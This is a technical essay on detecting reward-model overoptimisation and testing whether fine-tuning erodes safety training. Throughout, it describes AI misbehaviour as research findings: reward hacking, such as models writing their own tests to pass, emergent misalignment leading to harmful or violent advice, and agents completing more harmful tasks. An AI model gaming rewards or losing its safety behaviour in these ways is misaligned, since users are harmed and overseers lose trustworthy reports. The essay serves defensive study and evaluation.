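Measuring the true reward usually means paying people to compare outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

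Let d be the square root of KL(π‖π₀). The gain in gold score, in standard deviations, followed

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n.

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and β is not the penalty weight. In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy model had a smaller β, so the peak came later. The best-of-n formula, chosen using results up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

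The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative, α − β·log d − β, is zero. That gives

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gain at the peak is β·d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, d is about 4.5, which is 20 nats:

| KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

Stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor in divergence. A run that stops at a quarter of the peak's divergence loses 15% of the best gain, while one that stops at four times the peak's divergence loses 39%. These percentages are the same for every α and β, but the position of the peak is very sensitive to both. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, and raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves it to 7.

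*Direct alignment algorithms* such as DPO train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisers with three such algorithms and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, though a parabola in d fitted them about as well. Runs with a weak constraint peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. With DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the model's implied rewards showed which checkpoints were good.

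### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached. A stronger penalty made training level off sooner, but the model was no better than an unpenalised one at the same divergence. In this respect the penalty acted much like early stopping.

If that were always true, a developer who cannot compute the penalty would lose no average quality by stopping early instead. But the researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and other experiments gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues' penalised image generators made better images than unpenalised ones at the same reward. But *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that early stopping gave Llama2-7B a higher win rate than a KL penalty did. All these comparisons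 concern average quality, and two models with the same average can differ in how often they do something rare and harmful.

### Why a stopping step does not transfer

A developer who cannot measure d can still count training steps, but the same number of steps can move two models very different distances from their references. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose d rises by 0.01 per step. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at step 448. If a higher learning rate makes d rise twice as fast, the gain peaks at step 224, and a run that still stops at step 448 has reached a divergence of 80 nats and lost 39% of the peak gain.

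Model size also affects when to stop training. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, but it had diverged less from the reference at any given step.

The step at which a model starts hacking can vary even between repeats of the same run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one environment, for example, a model could write its own test function and pass it. The paper defined the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem moved the onset, and models that hacked more before training did not always reach it sooner. Using five runs to predict the median onset in five other runs of the same recipe gave an average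 error of 23.5%.

Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, reduced the error to 11.3%. It could help a developer choose a recipe, but it needs a reliable hack detector and earlier runs on the same problems. The onset it predicts is also a poor stopping point, because half the answers are already hacks by then.

The proxy reward may be a better guide than the step count. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the divergence. A developer could therefore run best-of-n on the reference, have an expensive judge score the chosen outputs, and note the proxy score at which the judge's scores peak. That proxy score is only a rough warning level for training, because reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n, and a KL penalty widened the gap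 between proxy and gold scores.

Even when the divergence can be measured, it may not warn a developer that accuracy is falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.007, which would have given a developer little cause for alarm. That figure is probably an average per token, because if it were the divergence between whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in accuracy to about six percentage points. Some of the decline may also be noise.

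### How much optimisation the preference data supports

A proxy that learned from more comparisons can withstand more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

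σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean.

With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The divergence beyond which this limit stops rising increases from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and each doubling of the data adds at most 0.7 nats to it.

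In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence that peak gain grows slowly with M than that it follows √(log M) exactly.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the reference model's answers rather than training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence for the same gain, so their limits in nats are not stopping points for a training run. The limits are more useful for choosing n in best-of-n, where ln n − (n−1)/n bounds the divergence and can be computed without output probabilities.

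### Warnings from other reward models

A second reward model, not used in training, can show when higher scores from the first no longer reflect real improvement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising against one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data. Scoring saved outputs takes little compute, so how soon the developer notices the problem depends mainly on how often they check.

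The second reward model gives no warning of flaws it shares with the first. If both reward length, both scores rise as the answers get longer. Reward models that started from different pretrained networks generalised better as a group than ones that differed only in fine-tuning, but even they shared some errors. A developer should therefore choose a second model built on a different pretrained network and, if possible, trained on different preference data.

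Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another possible signal. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models with different random seeds and subtracted a multiple of the variance of their scores from the average. If four models give an answer 3 and the fifth gives it 8, the average and the variance are both 4, so the penalty can cancel the fifth model's error. On its own, this penalty only reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL weight of 0.2 to do the same, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

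Developers can log disagreement among the models in an ensemble at every training step, without waiting for a separate evaluation. But if all five models give a worthless answer an 8, the variance is zero and the error goes undetected. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that enlarging an ensemble removes independent errors but not shared ones. Disagreement may also be a weak guide to error in general. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a negative result, from three seeds, for using disagreement to select examples, and cites an earlier study in which it did no better than random selection. Once the variance is part of the training reward, the policy learns to keep it low, so it is no longer an independent warning.

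The early stopping that beat a KL penalty on Llama2-7B used a detector for outputs that are outliers in the reward model's internal representation. The detector needs access to the reward model but not the policy's probabilities, so it could also work for an image generator. It would miss reward hacking whose outputs resemble ordinary ones in that representation.

### Falling diversity and rising gradients

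Overoptimised models often repeat themselves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models trained with direct alignment that concentrate on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful answers. A developer can measure this loss of diversity from samples alone, and it may begin early, as it did in the unpenalised ReToolSQL run.

But successful training also reduces diversity, because good answers to the same question resemble each other, so it is hard to set a threshold. A measure of overall similarity can also miss a small repeated trick, such as the word "galactic" in stories that otherwise differ. Comparing internal activations may reveal similarities that are not visible in the wording. In a case where the reward model had learned to favour apologies, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that similarities between the policy's activations clearly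 separated eight hacked answers from eight normal ones.

A developer with the weights can watch the gradient norm, which training computes anyway. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the norm rose as reward hacking occurred, so it gave little warning. Smoothing the curve over 30 steps would delay an alarm by about another 15 steps. The norm also jumped after each reference reset, when nothing was wrong, and it can stay low while a model exploits a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

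### Human review

People can notice exploits that no automatic measure was designed to find. *EasyTune* (2026), which fine-tunes a diffusion model of human movement, gives the example of a prompt that describes a person lifting a foot and putting it down again. An overoptimised model might make the person lift the foot continuously, which any viewer would notice.

Review is slow, but it can catch hacking early. In the training run that *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes, hacked answers became more common gradually before they dominated. Once 4.5% of outputs are hacks, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Reading the highest-scoring outputs as well should help, since hacks tend to be concentrated among them.

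An answer's appearance can mislead reviewers. As the legal model's accuracy fell, its answers scored higher on a measure of how lawyerly they looked. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions and from wrong to right on four. Reviewers therefore need an answer key, or the time and expertise to check claims themselves.

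### A stopping rule with a proof

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a rule that provably stops training before the true reward can fall. The rule represents each policy by its occupancy measure, which it treats as a point, and treats each reward as a direction. A policy's average reward rises in proportion to how far the policy moves in that reward's direction.

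Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's, and training is moving at an angle φ from the proxy's. In the worst case the movement is at an angle φ + θ from the true reward, which still improves as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. That is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a fraction of its largest possible value, the developer should stop when

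(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · (length of the proxy reward vector).

At θ = 30 degrees, training stops once progress falls below half the maximum rate.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, occupancy measures that the developer can calculate, and a known upper limit on θ. If the assumed limit is too low, the result can be as bad as training with no rule. The rule is the best possible in the worst case only if the rate of progress never increases during training, but it prevents a decline even if the rate does increase.

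In small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and the rule prevented this every time. However, using the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as *any* reward within θ might decline.

For a one-step generator and a single prompt, the distance in the rule is the MMD with an exact-match kernel. A developer could estimate it from samples for multiple-choice answers, but not for images, because two sampled images almost never match exactly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. A developer who has those judgements could also use them directly to decide when to stop.

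### A protocol

Most developers will need a simpler rule. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated one that stops a run after two consecutive declines in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. It stopped 99% of the runs that were hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point cut short 65% of healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed 62% of the hacking ones.

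These figures come from artificial curves in which healthy runs kept improving. On a plateau, three independent noisy scores will be in descending order one time in six, so two declines in a row are weak evidence. In the simulation, more noise raised the false alarm rate to 14%. Checking every 30% of the run instead of every 15% made the rule nearly useless, because most runs finished before it could trigger.

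A developer could adapt the rule as follows:

1. Before training, choose a held-out score that training does not use, such as a reward model with a different base. Set aside another judge and a separate set of prompts for a final check.
2. Save checkpoints often, especially at the start. The legal model had already got worse by step 45 of 476, before a check at 15% of the run would have taken place.
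3. Score every checkpoint on the same prompts, and report easy and hard prompts separately. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised runs, accuracy on the easiest mathematics problems rose slightly after step 250 while accuracy on the hardest fell.
4. Write down the stopping rule in advance. One option is to stop when two consecutive checkpoints score at least two standard errors below the best so far. Use jumps in disagreement, diversity or the gradient norm to trigger a human review.
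5. After stopping, return to the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best score. The overoptimisation curve is fairly flat near its peak, so this usually costs little and leaves the model closer to the reference.
6. Run the final check once, on that checkpoint. If it fails, change the reward or the data before training again, because continuing from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit.

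Because the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, a late alarm wastes computing time but doesn't make the final model worse. However, picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints overfits the score. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the developer estimates each one's win rate from a separate set of 400 prompts. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the highest estimate will be 4.7 points too high on average. The Gaussian bound in Aouad and colleagues' proof limits this average error to 6.1 points, even if the checkpoints' errors are correlated.

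Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this error, but it does not correct a bias in the judge. If the held-out reward model overrates confident answers, the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints tends to be the most overconfident one, and the same reward model will overrate it on new prompts too. The final check therefore needs a different judge as well as new prompts.

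## Testing whether safety training survived

A fine-tuned model can pass a final quality check and still have lost some of its safety training, because few quality checks include harmful requests. A small divergence on the training prompts does not rule this out, since the model may behave very differently from the reference on other prompts. The developer therefore has to test refusals, honesty and other trained behaviour directly.

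### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase the bad behaviour, both the prompts and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and lost ability must not explain the increase. A model trained to give bad medical advice does not meet this definition just by giving such advice, because that is the task it learned.

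Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-one adapter. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds. The data probably explains part of this gap, because insecure code is one of the weaker triggers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A little training on good examples seemed to reverse it quickly, but most of that recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

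### Four defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four harmful datasets: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. They compared four defences:

- A KL penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models on the training examples.
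- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal activations, taken at every fifth layer.
- SafeLoRA corrects a low-rank adapter after training. It uses the weight difference between the chat model and its base version as a safe direction, and projects adapter matrices onto it if they point too far away.
- *Interleaving* adds harmless, general instruction-following examples to the training data, here 5% extra.

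GPT-4o-mini then judged each model's answers to 24 open-ended general questions and to questions from the training domain. These are the average percentages over the four datasets:

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
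| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 20.5 | 3.3 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |

The middle column shows how well the model learned its intended task, which was harmful in this experiment. The KL penalty nearly halved that learning, while interleaving left it intact. Without a defence, general misalignment was only 4% after training on insecure code but 20% to 26% after training on the other three datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the KL penalty and interleaving means little.

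The KL penalty can also stop a model from learning harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues taught a model arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but with the penalty the model never got above 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, where it scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without. They also ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a smaller Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% at β = 0.1, but fell to 61% at β = 1. Adding 5% safe data left accuracy at 91%.

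LDIFS had almost no effect, including on how well the model learned the harmful task, and raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. The penalty may have been too weak at every setting tested. The result is a reason to distrust LDIFS as published, but it is weak evidence about a stronger penalty on activations.

More selective constraints have done better. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) first identifies a few internal features that control the misaligned behaviour, then discourages training from strengthening them. This cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the intended task, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers.

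Kaczér and colleagues also tested *preventive steering*, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. On Qwen2.5-32B, it cut average general misalignment from 30% to 0.6%, but misalignment in the training domain also fell, from 44% to 13%. At the same strength, steering reduced the GSM8K model's accuracy to 38%.

### Misalignment that a test can miss

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 bad examples, about 60% of its medical answers and 40% of its general answers were misaligned. They then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned even when only one example in six was bad. When they diluted the bad examples enough to eliminate general misalignment,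 the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They succeeded by adding a KL penalty measured on other subjects. While the model trained on medical questions, the penalty kept its answers to similar questions in fields such as finance close to the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, general misalignment returned.

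It is unclear why mixing in data worked so much better for Kaczér and colleagues. They used general requests instead of advice, and they counted a large reduction as a success, whereas Turner and colleagues wanted no general misalignment at all.

Turner and colleagues also found that the generally misaligned solution fitted the training data better and typically needed a smaller change in the weights. A penalty on weight distance could therefore favour the more dangerous model.

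With a weaker KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but gave some once the researchers scaled up the learned weight change. A developer can run the same check without output probabilities, even on a one-step generator, by repeating the safety test on θ₀ + αδ, where δ is the weight change and α is somewhat above 1. Large values of α can damage any model, so the developer also has to score coherence.

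Early stopping can hide a problem in a similar way. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, five of the seven runs that became misaligned had an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without statistically significant misalignment. A DeepSeek model, for example, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40. But with 720 responses per model, a small increase in misalignment could go undetected. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

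### Defences that work without a density

Most of these defences do not need output probabilities, though the evidence for all of them comes from language models.

| Defence | What it needs | Usable without a density? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Both models' output probabilities | No |
| Interleaving | Safe examples and a loss for learning from them | Yes |
| Distance between activations | Both models' activations | Yes, but LDIFS had almost no effect |
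| SafeLoRA | Weights of an aligned and an unaligned version | Yes |
| Blocking or steering features | Activations and a known harmful feature or direction | Yes |
| Early stopping | Checkpoints and a safety test | Yes |

A language model learns from mixed-in examples through their likelihood, which a one-step generator generally can't compute, so the generator needs a different loss. The developer could save the reference's outputs for a set of safety prompts and the noise that produced them, then train the new generator to reproduce those outputs from the same noise. A diffusion model can use its ordinary denoising loss. In reinforcement learning, the developer can add harmful requests to the training prompts and reward refusals.

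Customers who fine-tune a hosted model usually cannot see its activations or change its loss, but they can mix in safe data or lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Safety loss from harmless training

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on a new task predicts forgetting, and that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while supervised examples can pull it towards answers it would almost never have given.

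An experiment on a digit task tested whether forgetting depended on the divergence rather than the algorithm. The researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This makes dropping the penalty look less risky in reinforcement learning, but the language-model experiments measured abilities such as coding and following instructions and did not measure refusals.

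Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied safety itself. Let s(y) be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 otherwise, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). At the optimum of KL-penalised training, the share of safe answers to a prompt changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where both terms are computed under the reference. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same rewards, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. In the three-answer example, suppose that only C is unsafe. The covariance is −0.702 and the average weight is 1.8, so the share of safe answers falls by 0.39, from 99% to 60%.

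A mathematics checker gives no reward for answering a harmful request, so this theory predicts that the model's answers to such requests won't change. But the theory treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Emergent misalignment shows that training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to others.

Cho and colleagues gave 1,418 prompts on harmful or sensitive subjects to several Qwen models before and after training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while supervised training on reasoning raised it by about 25 points. In their own reinforcement learning runs, the KL weight was at most 0.001.

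The first average does not show that the 32-billion-parameter model became less safe. On the largest prompt set, that model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 15.7% after it. A mathematics model's rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, which pulled the average down. Developers should therefore look at the results for their own model.

The two supervised models, OpenThinker and s1.1, were trained on reasoning written by other models, which is a form of distillation. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, and their rates on the largest set were 27.5% and 50.3%. Filtering the teacher's data may not be enough to prevent such losses. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents trained on data from a model instructed to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions from the data did not remove the misalignment. There seem to be no comparable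 before-and-after tests for distilled image generators, so a developer should not assume that a one-step generator has kept its teacher's restrictions.

Agents can lose safety in ways that refusal rates do not show. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. The table gives percentages before and after training:

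| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 2 → 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 3 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 | 72 → 72 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 | 51 → 84 |

After training, the Qwen web agent refused more harmful tasks but also completed four times as many as before. Part of this increase may come from greater skill, since an agent that can hardly use a website cannot complete many harmful tasks on it. Greater skill is a less likely explanation for Llama's results on code, because its success on harmless tasks there did not change.

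*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) reports that search agents trained with a KL weight of 0.001 refused harmful requests about as often as before training, but the safety of their searches fell by more than two-thirds in the worst diagnostic test. A reward penalty on an internal direction associated with harmful searches restored search safety, and this penalty does not need output probabilities.

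### A paired safety test

A two-sample test can show that two models' outputs differ, but not whether the new model is less safe. For that, a developer can compare the models prompt by prompt:

1. Before training, list the behaviours to preserve and the largest acceptable increase in failures for each. Include harmless requests too, to catch a model that has started refusing everything.
2. Fix a broad set of prompts and keep it out of the training data, the reward and the choice of checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original eight questions for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, gave a rate of 20%. A set of 48 questions chosen in advance gave 6%.
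3. Run the reference and the fine-tuned model on every prompt with the same settings. For one-step generators, use the same noise vectors as well.
4. Hide from the judge which model produced each output, and score harm, refusal and coherence separately.
5. If possible, train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers of similar length. A change that appears in both models probably comes from fine-tuning in general and not from the content of the answers.
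6. For agents, run whole tasks in a sandbox and check what the agent did, as well as what it wrote.

Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that follows much of this procedure. Its 3,202 items cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and it leaves out items from the model's training domain. A refusal counts as a safe answer when a prompt asks for something dangerous, but EMERGE excludes refusals on prompts that test honesty, because otherwise a model that refused every question would look perfectly honest. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different results on individual behaviours, so a developer should report each behaviour separately.

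Text benchmarks can't replace the sixth step. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, scores on four standard benchmarks fell by similar amounts for every fine-tuned model, including those trained on harmless data, even though the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose both models answer 3,000 prompts once each. The reference fails on 30 and the fine-tuned model on 45, and 26 of these prompts are the same. The fine-tuned model alone then fails on b = 19 prompts, and the reference alone on c = 4. With n prompts, the estimated change in the failure rate and its standard error are

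(b − c)/n and √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

The failure rate has risen by 0.50 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.16 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.8. If the developer treated the paired results as two unrelated samples, the interval would run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the developer could mistake the decline in safety for chance.

The model passes if the upper end of the interval is below the largest increase that the developer decided in advance to accept. An interval that includes zero is not enough, because a very small test will nearly always produce one. In this example, the model would pass with a limit of one percentage point and fail with a limit of half a point.

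If the fine-tuned model never fails, the developer can still bound its failure rate. A model that fails with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million similar requests a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times.

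The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 responses are ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and the model handles a prompt the same way every time, the developer has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. A judge that catches only 80% of failures raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.125%. If the developer tests eight behaviours with 3,000 trials each and wants 95% confidence that all eight bounds hold, each bound rises to about 0.17%.

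For an agent, a trial should be a whole task, because a failure rate of 0.1% per step becomes almost 5% over 50 independent steps. Whole-task trials take longer to run, and 300 without a failure only show that the failure rate per task is below about 1%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts the developer sampled. If the prompts came from ordinary users, a clean result does not bound how often the model fails against an attacker who searches for prompts that work. An attacker who can try thousands of variations needs only one success, so the developer has to test resistance to attacks separately, with people or programs that adapt their prompts to the model's answers.
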